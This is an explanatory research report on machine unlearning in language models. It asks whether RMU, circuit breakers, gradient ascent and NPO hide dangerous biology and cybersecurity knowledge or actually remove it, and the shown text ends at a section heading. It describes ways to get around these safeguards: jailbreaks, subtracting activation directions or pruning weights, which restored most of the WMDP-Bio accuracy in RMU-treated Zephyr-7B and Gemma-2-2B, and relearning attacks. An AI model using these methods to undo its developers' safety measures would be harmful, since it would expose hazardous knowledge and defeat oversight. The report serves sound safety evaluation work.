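# Hidden or removed? What RMU, circuit breakers, ELM, gradient ascent and NPO change inside a language model

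## What it means to hide knowledge rather than remove it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. It began with privacy law. When someone asks a company to delete their records, deleting them doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), the earliest methods aimed to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data.

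With large language models, safety has become a second reason for unlearning. A model trained on much of the public internet has also been trained on papers about dangerous pathogens. Its developer can train it to refuse questions about these pathogens, but people keep finding prompts that get around refusals ("jailbreaks"). In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued for unlearning instead, because even a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not contain.

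That only works if the knowledge is really gone. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on this. The researchers took a model treated with RMU, then the leading method, and recovered most of the knowledge by subtracting a few vectors from the model's internal activations.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the model's activations on dangerous text toward a fixed random vector. Representation rerouting, the method behind "circuit breakers", turns those activations away from their original direction. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to predict text on the topic as it would if prompted to be a novice. Gradient ascent raises the model's prediction error on the text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but with a weaker push as the text becomes unlikely. All five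 methods aim to lower the model's performance on the unwanted topic, but they may do quite different things inside the model.

### How a transformer stores and passes on information

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token position a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on each position separately. Both parts apply a linear projection to the vector, compute a result from the projection, and add that result back to the vector.

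In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. Its value at a particular layer and position is an activation. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from those scores.

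Knowledge can be hidden because each layer adds to the stream, and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, what it writes stays there unless a later layer actively cancels it. Suppose an unlearning method teaches an early layer to add one huge fixed vector whenever the text is about pathogens. Everything the other layers had already written is still there, but the later layers now receive a sum unlike anything they met in training, so they produce garbage. If the vector were removed, they could work as before. A different method might instead rewrite the weights that used to supply the facts, leaving nothing to uncover. The two models could still get identical scores on a multiple-choice test.

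A direction in activation space is a vector r of length 1. The dot product h·r measures how far an activation h extends along r. A meaningful direction need not line up with any one coordinate of the activation. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore have to estimate the direction they want from data.

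### The texts, the scores and LoRA

Unlearning methods usually use two collections of text. The forget set contains text about what the model should lose, such as papers on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the retain set contains text about what it should keep, such as general biology.

Studies usually measure success on dangerous biology with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 four-choice questions, so blind guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues did not want to publish truly dangerous facts, so they used questions about precursors, neighbours and components of those facts as a proxy. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows. For general ability, most studies use MMLU,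 a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Łucki and colleagues score the model on whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, not on a written answer. A model that would refuse in conversation therefore still gets a score for the letter it would have picked. This method can detect knowledge hidden behind a refusal, but not knowledge hidden in subtler ways.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap way to train a model further. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that an input x now gives

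Wx + BAx

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA with a rank-8 addition trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers use LoRA both for unlearning and for testing whether unlearning lasts.

### What would count as removal

"Unlearning" has become a loose word. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML conference about the overuse of the term, want to reserve it for one thing. Take the full training data D and a precisely specified forget set F, and let R be everything in D except F. Training involves randomness, so training on R would give a whole distribution of possible models. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow that same distribution. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions stays under some tolerance:

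Dist(unlearned models, models trained on R) ≤ τ

Under this definition, the distance can measure differences in weights or behaviour, but the reference point must be a model that never trained on the forget set. In this report, "removal" means a match with that model.

Under this standard, a model that refuses to answer questions about the forget set may still not have unlearned it. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trained a model on mathematical reasoning traces it had no right to use. If the model refuses every question from that dataset but is still better at mathematics because of it, the data still influences the model. But if facts from the forget set also appear in R, a retrained model will know them, and so should a correctly unlearned one.

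On this account, much of what papers call unlearning belongs in other categories. Gradient ascent and NPO are forms of likelihood suppression, which makes certain outputs improbable. RMU is a form of obfuscation, which scrambles the internal representations so that the model becomes useless on the topic. Other categories include refusal training, which teaches the model to say "I don't know", knowledge editing, which overwrites one answer with another, and filters around the model, which leave its weights unchanged. These labels sort methods by purpose, though, and the authors say that the categories overlap. A method meant only to suppress outputs could still destroy the stored knowledge, and measurement is needed to find out whether it did.

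The obvious objection to this definition is that nobody is going to retrain a frontier model from scratch to check an unlearning paper. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even when it is expensive to apply, and that researchers without a retrained model should name a stand-in or claim something weaker. Another objection is that for many products it is enough if the system does not answer. They accept this where the goal is limited to controlling outputs. That standard seems a poor fit for dangerous knowledge in a model with public weights, because anyone can modify the model to try to make it answer.

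Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, because its target is a field of knowledge rather than a defined piece of the training data. The methods in this report therefore have no official reference model, one that never read the material, to be compared with. A score of 25%, which is chance level, is not obviously the right target either. A model that had never seen the forget set might still work out some of the answers from ordinary biology, and then an unlearned model at chance level would be further from the reference than one scoring somewhat higher.

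Other definitions avoid retraining. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that, ideally, the mutual information between the model's weights and the forget set should approach zero, meaning that the weights contain almost no information about the forget set. This definition is precise but very hard to measure in a model with billions of weights. Łucki and colleagues use a practical criterion for safety purposes, under which unlearning has failed if there is even one way to recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them only with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

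Most experiments in this area follow that last approach and look for evidence that knowledge is hidden, rather than showing directly that it was removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods in general change a model's outputs while the knowledge remains in its hidden representations.

### Four ways to look for hidden knowledge

A linear probe is a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as which answer is correct. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form a linear classifier can read.

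Probe results are easy to misread. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows what a careful probe takes, although its subject is not unlearning but why Llama 3.3 70B responds to some prompts with a clarifying question instead of an answer. Each activation had 8,192 numbers and there were only 100 examples, so a probe would fit its training data perfectly even if the labels were noise. The study therefore scored the probe only on held-out examples and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866, where chance is 0.5. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a far smaller model that had never produced the responses in question, so a good part of the signal was in the prompts themselves. The rest shows only that the information is present in the larger model, which might not use it.

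What a probe is trained to predict also matters. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), probes told two versions of each prompt apart with an accuracy of 0.99 before unlearning and 0.93 to 0.99 after it. But a model can distinguish two prompts without having the tendency that the training was supposed to remove. When the study tried to predict the tendency itself (which items the original model would cave on), its probes were barely better than chance, and it left open whether any precursor of the behaviour had survived. That seems right, because if a probe cannot find something in the original model, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence that unlearning removed it.

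The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer, as though that layer were the last. For WMDP, Łucki and colleagues compare the scores of the four answer letters after every layer. In Zephyr-7B, the model they started from, the correct answers become readable at layer 19. If an unlearned model had the right answer at layer 19 and the wrong one at the end, the later layers would be suppressing the right answer.

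Failing to recover knowledge through the lens doesn't by itself show that the knowledge is gone. The lens uses a fixed matrix. As Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) explain in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, if unlearning has rotated or distorted the representations, the matrix no longer fits them, and the lens recovers nothing whether or not the knowledge is there. This caution applies to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that recall of the forget set through the lens fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and took that as confirmation that the knowledge had been removed from the internal representations.

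One way to test whether knowledge is hidden or removed is to copy activations from the unlearned model into the original, layer by layer, and see whether the original can still complete the answer. Repeating this with a model that never trained on the facts gives a baseline, which is possible because the TOFU benchmark uses fictitious facts. The score runs from 0 (knowledge intact) to 1 (as absent as in the never-trained model). In one example, from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the true answer, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and the copying method gave 0.209. The lens showed complete erasure from layer 7 to layer 13, but the original model could still use most of the knowledge those layers held.

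The lens still has some use. Across 60 models, half of them trained on the facts and half not, it separated the two groups nearly as well as the copying method did (an AUC of 0.927 against 0.971, where 1 is perfect separation). It is least reliable when an unlearning method has shifted the representations, as RMU and representation rerouting are designed to do.

Direction removal is more of an experiment than an observation, since it changes what the model computes. Given an activation h and a unit vector r, it computes

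h' = h − (h·r)r

The new activation h' has no component along r, because r·r = 1 and so h'·r = h·r − (h·r)(r·r) = 0. Its components at right angles to r don't change.

To estimate r, a researcher runs the original and the unlearned model on the same forget-set text, averages the activations of each, and takes the difference:

r = (mean of unlearned − mean of original) / (length of that difference)

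This is the difference-in-means estimate, which measures the average shift that unlearning introduced. Łucki and colleagues estimate a separate direction for each layer. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), which studies how models represent whether a statement is true, subtracts its direction at every layer and every token position. Subtracting it everywhere makes sense because later layers can add the component back after an earlier layer has lost it.

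If the lost ability returns after the subtraction, this is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The weights have not changed, and a vector that is the same for every question cannot contain the answers to 1,273 different questions, so the answers must have come from the model. The experiment still needs a control with a random direction to show that the particular direction matters. *From Behavior to Mechanism* includes such a control. Removing the estimated direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, even though it changed the wording of most responses.

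The subtraction can also damage the model. It sets the component along r to zero, which may not be its original value. If the original model typically had a value of 2 along r and unlearning raised it to 7, the subtraction overshoots and produces activations the model has never had. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that nothing guarantees the result will be a meaningful activation, and reports one model whose output collapsed into nonsense. Any such result should therefore be reported with MMLU scores. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions from their NPO model, its MMLU accuracy dropped from 52.1% to 45.6%. After that much damage, a modest WMDP score could mean that the knowledge is missing or just that the model is broken.

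The last test is relearning, in which researchers train the unlearned model a little more and measure how quickly the ability returns. If they train it on text from the forget set, the model may be learning the facts again. Łucki and colleagues therefore also used text with little or no connection to the questions, reasoning that it could not have taught the model the answers. Lee and colleagues add a control that follows from their definition of removal, giving the never-trained model the same extra training and comparing the gains. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it probably retained some of what it had learned. Researchers disagree about how strongly a fast recovery supports that conclusion.

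### The recovered gap

Raw scores are hard to compare between studies, because the models start from different places and lose different amounts. A simple fraction helps:

recovered gap = (accuracy after the test − unlearned accuracy) / (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 70% on WMDP-Bio, falls to 30% after unlearning, and rises to 60% after a researcher removes a direction. The recovered gap is (60 − 30) / (70 − 30), or 0.75, so the model regained three quarters of what it seemed to have lost.

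The fraction is sensitive to small errors when the gap is small. An error of two points in the final accuracy shifts the fraction by 0.05 if the gap is 40 points, and by 0.4 if it is 5. Łucki and colleagues concentrate on biology partly because their models lost much less accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, and the results there varied erratically. The fraction is also an average, so a value of 0.5 could mean that every question became somewhat easier or that half the facts returned in full. Lee and colleagues found a very uneven split with their own erasure score. In one model trained to say "I don't know", yes/no questions scored 0.624, while names, titles and other facts all scored below 0.05.

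A high recovered gap suggests that the knowledge was hidden rather than removed, provided the test could not have supplied the answers itself. Direction removal fairly clearly meets this condition, but relearning meets it only to the extent that its training text is unrelated to the answers.

A low value is much weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The test might have targeted the wrong direction. The disturbance might span several directions, so subtracting one would leave the others in place, or it might not be described by directions at all. The test might also have damaged the model while uncovering the knowledge, so that the two effects cancelled out. A model that had never seen the forget set would get a low value too, so we can't use the value alone to distinguish such a model from one whose knowledge is hidden in a way that nobody has yet thought to undo.

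## RMU: one added direction, and what remains without it

RMU is a good first case because its training objective specifies exactly where the activations should go. Li and colleagues choose one early layer, ℓ, and draw a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout training. The objective trains the model to move its activations at layer ℓ to a large multiple of u on forget-set text and to leave them unchanged on other text.

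### The losses and the trained weights

Let h(t) be the activation at layer ℓ and token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) the activation at the same place in a frozen copy of the original. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

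The bars stand for the length of a vector, so both losses are averages of squared distances. c sets how far the target lies from zero, and α sets how heavily training penalizes changes on ordinary text. Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and c = 300 and α = 350 for the larger Yi-34B. Neither loss measures the model's answers, so training could make both losses small without altering any stored facts, as long as the activations at layer ℓ ended up close to their targets.

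The direction of u has no meaning. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model behave like a novice. When Li and colleagues tested its parts separately, they found that CUT worked because it made the activations longer. A random direction performed just as well as the novice one. In Yi-34B, the activations on the biology forget set grew abruptly longer after about 200 training steps, while those on ordinary biology text stayed close to their original length. Later layers handle activations this long poorly. Most current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it, so a very long added vector shrinks everything else in the stream.

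RMU trains only a small part of the model. Li and colleagues update layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, and within these layers only the MLPs. Their released code is narrower still and changes only the output matrix of each MLP. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, and its output is a sum over them:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is how strongly neuron i fires on the current input, and wᵢ is the vector that it writes to the residual stream when it fires. The input matrix determines the firing strengths, and the columns of the output matrix are the written vectors. RMU therefore leaves alone the conditions under which a neuron fires and changes what it writes. (Neurons in the second and third trained layers may still fire differently, because their input has changed.)

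For Zephyr-7B, ℓ is 7, so RMU changes layers 5, 6 and 7 of the model's 32, which are numbered from 0. Layers 8 to 31 keep their original weights. The original model's answers only become readable around layer 19, so these unchanged layers perform much of the computation that produces them. Li and colleagues themselves wrote that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

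RMU does very well on the usual benchmarks. It lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% for Zephyr-7B and from 75.3% to 30.7% for Yi-34B, while their MMLU scores fell by only one and two points, respectively. But the MMLU average hides a much larger loss in virology, where Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about chance level. On college biology, it fell only from 68.1% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set because they had found that retain text too similar to the forget set taught the model the unwanted material again. Training therefore did not distinguish harmless virology from dangerous virology, and RMU disrupted both.

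Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes at every layer of the RMU models on half of the WMDP questions and scored them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

The location of the trained weights suggests a different explanation. Adding the same vector to every activation can't make a linear probe fail, because the probe's constant term absorbs the shift. But if a disturbed input prevents the layers after layer 7 from computing the answer, a probe can't find it in their activations. The facts could still be intact in those layers' weights.

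### Why a fixed target makes one shift enough

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, splits RMU's forget loss into two parts. Take m activations h₁ to hₘ on forget-set text, and let h̄ be their mean. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

average of ‖hⱼ − c·u‖² = ‖h̄ − c·u‖² + average of ‖hⱼ − h̄‖²

On the right, the mean term measures how far the centre of the activations is from the target, and the spread term measures how much the activations differ from one another.

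For example, suppose two activations are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the target is (10, 0). Each has a squared distance of 9² + 2² = 85 from the target. Their mean is (1, 0), so the mean term is 81 and the spread term is 4. Adding the vector (9, 0) to both activations reduces the loss from 85 to 4 but leaves the difference between them unchanged. To remove the remaining 4, training would have to make the activations identical.

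The model can only tell one pathogen from another through differences of this kind. If the target is far away compared with the spread of the activations, training can remove most of the forget loss by adding the same vector to all of them, which leaves those differences unchanged.

The gradient also favours this solution. At each token it is proportional to h(t) − c·u, which is nearly the same vector for every token when c·u is much longer than h(t). Every forget-set text then pushes the output matrices to write more of u. The model already has neurons that fire on text about pathogens, so training only needs to add some u to their output. The heavily weighted retain loss discourages adding u to the output of neurons that fire on ordinary text.

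At the exact minimum of the forget loss, all forget-set activations would be identical, which is how *Forget What Comes Next* describes RMU. A model at that minimum would pass no information about the question to its later layers, so subtracting a vector could not recover the answers. If direction removal recovers them, training must have stopped well short of the minimum, with the mean activation close to its target but much of the variation around the mean still present.

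*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* finds a weakness in the other part of the gradient, h(t). A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of principal directions, so h(t) has large components along them, and the paper argues that changes along these directions are easy to reverse. Its variant of RMU removes the principal directions from h(t) before computing the loss. This explanation is compatible with the earlier one, which is about the target that RMU moves the activations toward.

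Other variants change the target but still seem to allow the shortcut. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU as adjusting c to the length of the original activations while still pushing along u. It also tests RSV, whose target is the original activation plus a random vector. Because this target is a shifted copy of the original, the loss doesn't require the differences between activations to disappear. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) divided its forget set into parts and gave each part its own random vector. Accuracy on WMDP, the usual measure, stayed near chance, as it had with a shared vector, but a model could reach this score with a few shifts as easily as with one.

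### Removing the direction from Zephyr-7B

In July 2024 Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days examining the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They ran it and the original model on a handful of dangerous prompts and compared the activations at the last token. The two sets of activations were close up to layer 8, where they suddenly diverged and the RMU model's activations became much larger in norm. The RMU loss applies to the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8.

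They then estimated the added direction separately for biology and cybersecurity, as the difference between the two models' mean activations, and removed both directions from the RMU model's activations at all layers. The activations returned to roughly their normal length and became much more similar to the original ones.

The model also became coherent again, but its answers were not always right. Arditi and Chughtai asked about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a particular drug. The original model named one. The RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. With the directions removed, it replied fluently that no such mutation was known, which is false. Removing the directions restored the model's ability to write about the topic, but this example doesn't show how much of its knowledge returned.

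WMDP gives a better measure. Łucki and colleagues report an accuracy of 54.2% for this kind of removal on WMDP-Bio, and they measured 64.4% for the original model and 29.9% for the RMU model. The recovered gap is

(54.2 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9) = 24.3 / 34.5 ≈ 0.70

Arditi and Chughtai's own figure is about 71%, and Li and colleagues' slightly different scores for the two models give the same result. For cybersecurity, Arditi and Chughtai recovered about 45% of a gap half as wide.

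They called the part that came back "shallow" unlearning and the rest "deep". The "shallow" label is hard to dispute, since subtracting two fixed vectors can't have supplied the answers. At least 70% of the apparent loss on WMDP-Bio therefore came from a disturbance that masked knowledge the model still had.

### The neurons that write the added vector

Arditi and Chughtai suggested an explanation for the remaining 30%, based on which weights RMU trains. Because the input matrices stay fixed, the only neurons that can write u on dangerous text but not elsewhere are those that already fired on dangerous text. Those neurons presumably helped the model answer questions on the topic. If training shifts their output toward u, their original output is lost. Removing u afterwards would stop the disturbance but not restore that output.

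This depends on what exactly "bend" means. Any change to a neuron's output vector consists of a part along u and a part at right angles to it:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + kᵢu + vᵢ

If training only added u, vᵢ would be zero, and direction removal would restore the old output except for its small component along u. The neuron's old contribution is lost only if vᵢ cancels part of the old wᵢ. Once the activations have been shifted, the mean term of the forget loss does little to encourage this cancellation. The spread term does encourage it, because making the activations alike requires cancelling whatever makes them different. So the hypothesis amounts to the claim that RMU also reduced the spread term somewhat.

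Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive. The original and RMU weights are both public, so it should be possible to test the idea by comparing the three output matrices before and after training and measuring how much of the change lies along u.

A pruning experiment by Łucki and colleagues provides indirect evidence on this question. They identified 0.9% of the RMU model's weights as responsible for its poor performance on the dangerous topic and set them to zero. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 29.9% to 54.0%, nearly the same as after removing one direction. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.1% to 56.5%.

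Setting a weight to zero can't restore its earlier value, so the model recovered 70% of the gap without whatever those weights had originally contributed. This is consistent with a small group of weights adding the disturbance. The missing 30% might be what those weights used to contribute, as the hypothesis predicts, or it might equally be a disturbance that other weights were still adding.

### The same test on Gemma-2-2B

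*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, March 2026) repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. It is an unreviewed note based on an undergraduate thesis, but it reports a control and a full table of accuracies.

The study drew 300 questions each from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP and computed difference-in-means directions at every layer for each of the last five tokens. It then used three checks to choose among these candidates. Removing the direction from the RMU model should make its output more coherent, adding it to the original model should make that model's output less coherent, and removing it from the original model should change little. The best candidates were at layer 9. The final direction was the average of the biology and cybersecurity directions.

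The study judged coherence with a linear probe trained on labels from another language model. The probe was mediocre (an AUC just above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance), and the study's author calls the labels subjective. A bad probe could have led to a worse choice of direction, which would make the recovered gap too low. It could not have inflated the recovery, because the final test counts correct answers.

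| Condition | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.76 | 34.93 | 49.73 |
| After RMU | 25.61 | 26.77 | 43.35 |
| Shared direction removed | 50.59 | 32.16 | 47.34 |
| Random direction removed | 25.22 | 26.67 | 43.71 |
| Biology direction removed | 50.43 | 29.49 | 47.32 |
| Cybersecurity direction removed | 48.39 | 33.82 | 47.14 |

duahaulaplanh reports that removing the shared direction recovered 74.2% of the gap on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity. The accuracies in the table give about 75.4% and 66.1%, a small difference. Removing the random vector, which had the same length and was at right angles to the shared direction, recovered nothing. So the effect depends on this particular direction and isn't a side effect of tampering with the activations.

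RMU also lowered this model's MMLU score by more than six points, and removing the shared direction restored four of those points. The added vector must have been appearing on many ordinary questions too, causing much of the loss.

The biology and cybersecurity directions were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 at many layers (1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). The note takes this as evidence that the model had learned one shared mechanism for both topics. However, Li and colleagues draw the entries of u uniformly between 0 and 1, so all of them are positive and even independently drawn vectors point in broadly the same direction. The average product of two independent entries is 1/4 and the average square of an entry is 1/3, so the expected cosine similarity of two such vectors is about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75. If the study drew its vectors the same way, most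 of the similarity comes from the sampling, even if each topic had its own vector. If both topics shared one vector, the similarity would follow directly from the loss.

The study also investigated what produces the added direction. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors are called features, and many of them respond to a recognizable subject. The study computed which changes to the residual stream at layer 5 would most increase the component along the added direction a few layers later, and compared these changes with the features.

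In the original model, the best matches were generic, such as features for C++ memory management and statistical terms. In the RMU model, they included features for infectious diseases and medical imaging. The note concludes that the model builds the direction from its own knowledge of the forgotten topic.

The word "builds" could mislead here. RMU fixes the target direction at random before training starts, so its content has nothing to do with disease. The gradients show that disease features now switch that direction on. This is expected, since RMU leaves the firing conditions of the first trained neurons alone and has to make the vector appear on one topic only. The finding also supports the first half of Arditi and Chughtai's hypothesis, that RMU reuses the topic's machinery to write the disturbance. The features don't show whether that machinery loses its old function in the process.

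The note makes one attempt to account for the remaining part. After the shared direction was removed, a few biology-related features still stood out, the strongest of them for medical conditions and healthcare. Removing this feature as well raised WMDP-Bio from 50.59% to 51.68%, but it also raised cybersecurity from 32.16% to 33.71% and MMLU by 0.7 points. If the feature were part of a separate mechanism for suppressing biology, removing it shouldn't help just as much with cybersecurity.

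### Is the remainder deep?

Both studies calculate the "deep" part by subtracting the accuracy that direction removal restores from the total drop in accuracy. They attribute the remainder to changes in the weights, and duahaulaplanh calls it a genuine and diffuse modification of the weights. But the remainder also includes any disturbance that the chosen direction failed to capture. The layers after layer 7 process the added vector and add their own results, so the disturbance may well point in a different direction at layer 15 than at layer 8.

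For Zephyr-7B, imperfect subtraction seems to explain nearly all of the remaining accuracy loss. Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer and restored the original accuracy of 64.7%. Removing the directions only at the three layers RMU had trained was also enough, and removing the one at layer 7 alone gave 56.7%, recovering 0.78 of the gap. They kept the RMU weights throughout. If the neurons RMU changed had lost something the model needed for these questions, subtraction could not have restored it.

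The comparison with Arditi and Chughtai is imperfect because Łucki and colleagues also estimated their directions from different text, namely multiple-choice questions in the same format as the test. Some of the improvement may come from better-matched data rather than the larger number of directions. Either way, the "deep" 30% disappeared without any change to the weights.

How much of RMU's effect seems to remain depends heavily on how one estimates the direction. Łucki and colleagues also tried the procedure without the original model, comparing the RMU model's activations on dangerous questions with its activations on Wikipedia text, and got 52.5% accuracy. When they used the main axis of variation in the activations (the first principal component) instead of a difference in means, accuracy was 53.7% with the questions formatted as a chat and 34.1% without that formatting. For the same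 model, one would conclude from the 34.1% that 88% of RMU's effect was deep, and from the 64.7% that none of it was.

According to Łucki and colleagues, once the text contains something the model associates with the dangerous topic, RMU distorts the activations of every later token. They also altered the surface form of the WMDP-Bio questions until the added direction was only weakly present at layer 7. On these questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model.

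That is good evidence that the rest of the network still works, but weak evidence about the bent neurons. If those neurons hardly fire on the altered text, they contribute little in the original model either, so the comparison can't show whether RMU damaged what they write. The full recovery at the original wording is better evidence on whether it did. But a four-choice test is coarse, so the model could regain its old accuracy and still have lost details that the questions don't cover.

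The question remains open for Gemma-2-2B. The study removed its estimated directions only one at a time, and it acknowledges that the remainder has no mechanistic explanation yet and that the disturbance may occupy several directions. As a remedy, it proposes searching during training for the single direction that most disrupts the output and penalizing activations that extend along it, but it reports no experiments with this. It lists Adaptive RMU among the variants that still need the same examination.

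The cybersecurity results show that the label "deep" means little for now. The study recovered 33.6% of the accuracy gap by removing the biology direction, 65.8% by removing the shared direction and 84.8% by removing the cybersecurity direction. The "deep" share of the same model would therefore range from 15% to 66%. The gap is only about 8 points, and with 1,987 questions each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. The original model scored 34.93%, only ten points above guessing, so it had little cybersecurity knowledge for RMU to hide or remove.

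## Circuit breakers: turning representations away from their original direction

Unlike RMU's loss, which sets a target for the activations, the loss in representation rerouting only requires them to stop pointing in their original direction. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed the method as a defence against jailbreaks and describe it as an extension of RMU. Attackers can keep inventing new prompts, but whatever the prompt, the model has to pass through the corresponding internal states to write a given harmful answer. Zou and colleagues try to make those states unusable, so that the model starts producing nonsense partway through the answer.

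### The loss and the training

As before, let h be an activation in the model under training and h₀ the activation at the same place in a frozen copy of the original. Their cosine similarity is

cos(h, h₀) = h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text

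retain loss = ‖h − h₀‖ on other text

The rerouting loss is zero when the angle between the new and old activations is 90 degrees or more. The retain loss is the same as RMU's, except that the distance between the new and old activations isn't squared.

The weights of the two losses change during training. At step s out of S,

total loss = α(1 − s/2S) · rerouting loss + α(s/2S) · retain loss

At the start, the rerouting loss has the full weight α and the retain loss has almost none. By the last step, each has a weight of α/2. Training therefore begins mostly by disrupting the model, then increasingly repairs the damage to its handling of ordinary text while the disruption continues. Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct (α = 10) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (α = 5) this way for 150 steps.

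Circuit breakers apply the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and train LoRA additions to every linear module in layers 0 to 20. Both models have 32 layers, so the last 11 keep their original weights. RMU changes only the MLPs of three layers, whereas rerouting can change both the MLPs and attention in 21 layers. Rerouting could therefore alter stored knowledge in far more places, but its loss doesn't require it to alter any.

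The harmful text consists of requests and answers that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse and, for Llama-3, extra refusals. Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests. A request can put such a model into a refusing state, and training would then disrupt the refusal instead of the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues therefore included answers without the requests that led to them, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

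### Blocking answers and unlearning facts

Researchers have used rerouting for two purposes. Zou and colleagues used it to block harmful answers of all kinds, including threats and fraud, which need little specialist knowledge. They measured success by how often the model complied with harmful requests. Llama-3's average compliance rate across direct requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on MMLU.

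A result like this is weak evidence of what the model knows. Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and training a linear probe to detect harmful text in its activations. If the probe flagged a token, the system stopped the answer and printed a refusal. Across five test conditions, Llama-3's average compliance was 32.6% without a defence, 9.0% with the probe and 3.1% with rerouting. The probe had the easier test, since none of the attacks targeted it. Still, it prevented most of the harmful answers without changing the model's weights, so the model kept all its knowledge.

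The second use is unlearning a body of knowledge. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, applied the rerouting loss to Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline for their own method. They selected 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. For each question, they wrote three short sentences stating the fact behind it, and used these sentences as the forget set. Unlearning succeeds here if the model scores lower on the questions. The best loss they tried on the model's final output stopped the model from producing the answers, but not from recognizing them in a multiple-choice question. Losses on internal representations prevented both.

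However, in one of their rerouting runs on cybersecurity, accuracy fell and then abruptly rose again during training. Sondej and Yang attribute the rise to the retain loss undoing the earlier progress. Their retain set was general web text about computer science. It may have contained a few of the facts, and the retain loss does train the model to match the original model's activations, but neither seems likely to have retaught so many specific answers so suddenly. It is more likely that the facts were in the model all along and that training on the retain set removed whatever was blocking them.

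### Inside the model during a harmful answer

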